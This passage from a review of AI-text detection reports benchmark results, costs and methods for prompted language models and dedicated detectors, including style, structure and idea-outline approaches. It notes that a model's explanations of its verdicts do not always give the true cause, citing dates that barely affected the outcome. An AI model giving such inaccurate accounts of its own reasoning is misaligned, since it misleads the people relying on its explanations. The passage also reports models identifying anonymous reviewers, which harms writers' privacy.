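| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 76.0% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.5% | |
| ProseLens | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

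The last column includes human texts that a model had only polished, sometimes very lightly. Pangram has no score there because it uses a different definition of AI editing.

On a larger set of 9,687 human texts, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one and Pangram 4.1 none. The benchmarks are public, so the models might have seen some of the texts in training. In a test to check this, accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

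This ability is recent. Accuracy on prose rose from 55% with GPT-4o (2024) to 75% with GPT-5.2 (2025), so prompting is worth retesting for researchers who rejected it because of older experiments. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its standard price. Running a small encoder locally is still much cheaper than either.

The models also explain their verdicts in ordinary language, with quotations from the text. For example, they cite hedged statements as signs of AI prose and precise technical details as signs of human ideas. Different models mostly cited the same evidence but agreed less on which piece decided the verdict.

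These explanations are easier to read than feature weights, but they do not always give the true cause of a verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents. For both prose and ideas, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt again. The dates therefore had little influence on the verdicts.

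Detection can also put writers' privacy at risk. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from the text alone. An editor who uses such a model to check anonymous reviews is giving them to a system that can often identify the writer.

### Learned style, structure and ideas

A network can learn measures of style instead of relying on hand-written rules. One method trains an encoder on texts by many known authors, so that it gives similar vectors to texts by the same person and different vectors to texts by different people. These style vectors can replace the hand-written features in a combined detector. They don't require a parser, but the detector loses its readable features because the numbers in the vectors don't correspond to named features. Style vectors also need the same controls as hand-written features.

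Another approach measures how a document presents its material. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 versions by five language models. Another language model answered fixed questions about each post, such as whether it stated its thesis before the first section. A classifier using 176 of these structural features had a macro F1 of 97.0% on posts from companies absent from its training data. After the generators had reworded their own posts, it still scored 96.1%.

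Madler takes this as evidence that structure survives rewording better than word choice does. But a classifier using 27 style features, scored in the same way, fell by almost the same amount, from 88.1% to 87.1%, so this test doesn't show that structure is more robust than style. The method also needs 11 language model calls per post, while a frontier model can classify a post in one.

IdeaLens is designed to ignore wording altogether. A language model reduces each document to an outline of its claims and events, and the detector classifies the outline. On English documents written entirely by humans or entirely by machines, it is less accurate than ProseLens, catching 91.1% of machine texts at a similar false-positive rate. It does better when the ideas and the words come from different sources. Of 50 stories that people wrote from AI-generated outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% and ProseLens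 flagged none. An organisation that allows AI editing but wants original ideas would need this kind of detector, and measures of sentence length or vocabulary could not replace it.

Outlines also reduce the work of adding languages, because the language model writes them in English whatever the document's language. IdeaLens was trained only on English, yet in 24 other languages it caught 95.3% of documents that a model wrote from only a topic, compared with 82.5% for ProseLens. Building the training set cost about $66,400, but the developers have released both the data and the detector.

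### Features at the strength of current detectors

Most published gains from stylometric features come from adding them to small encoders, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA-small, and testing on text from older generators, such as GPT-2 and early versions of ChatGPT. These gains are therefore poor evidence of what the same features would add to ProseLens or a frontier model. Mady and colleagues used a larger encoder and more training data, which is closer to current practice, and found that the features made almost no difference in-domain.

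In Madler's baselines on the unedited blog posts, the recent encoder ModernBERT and a stylometric classifier with 144 features each had a macro F1 of 100.0%, so combining them could not have raised the score. The stylometric result shows that hand-crafted features can still separate the output of recent models from human writing, although Madler attributes part of the result to formatting. It does not show that they add anything to an encoder.

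A useful test needs texts on which strong detectors still fail. Human writing that a model has polished is one candidate, since ProseLens recognised only 48.2% of the documents with human ideas and AI prose. Shan and colleagues' weak results on edited text make a large gain on such text unlikely. But because ProseLens is open, researchers can measure the gain by adding hand-crafted features to it, with the same controls as for a smaller encoder.
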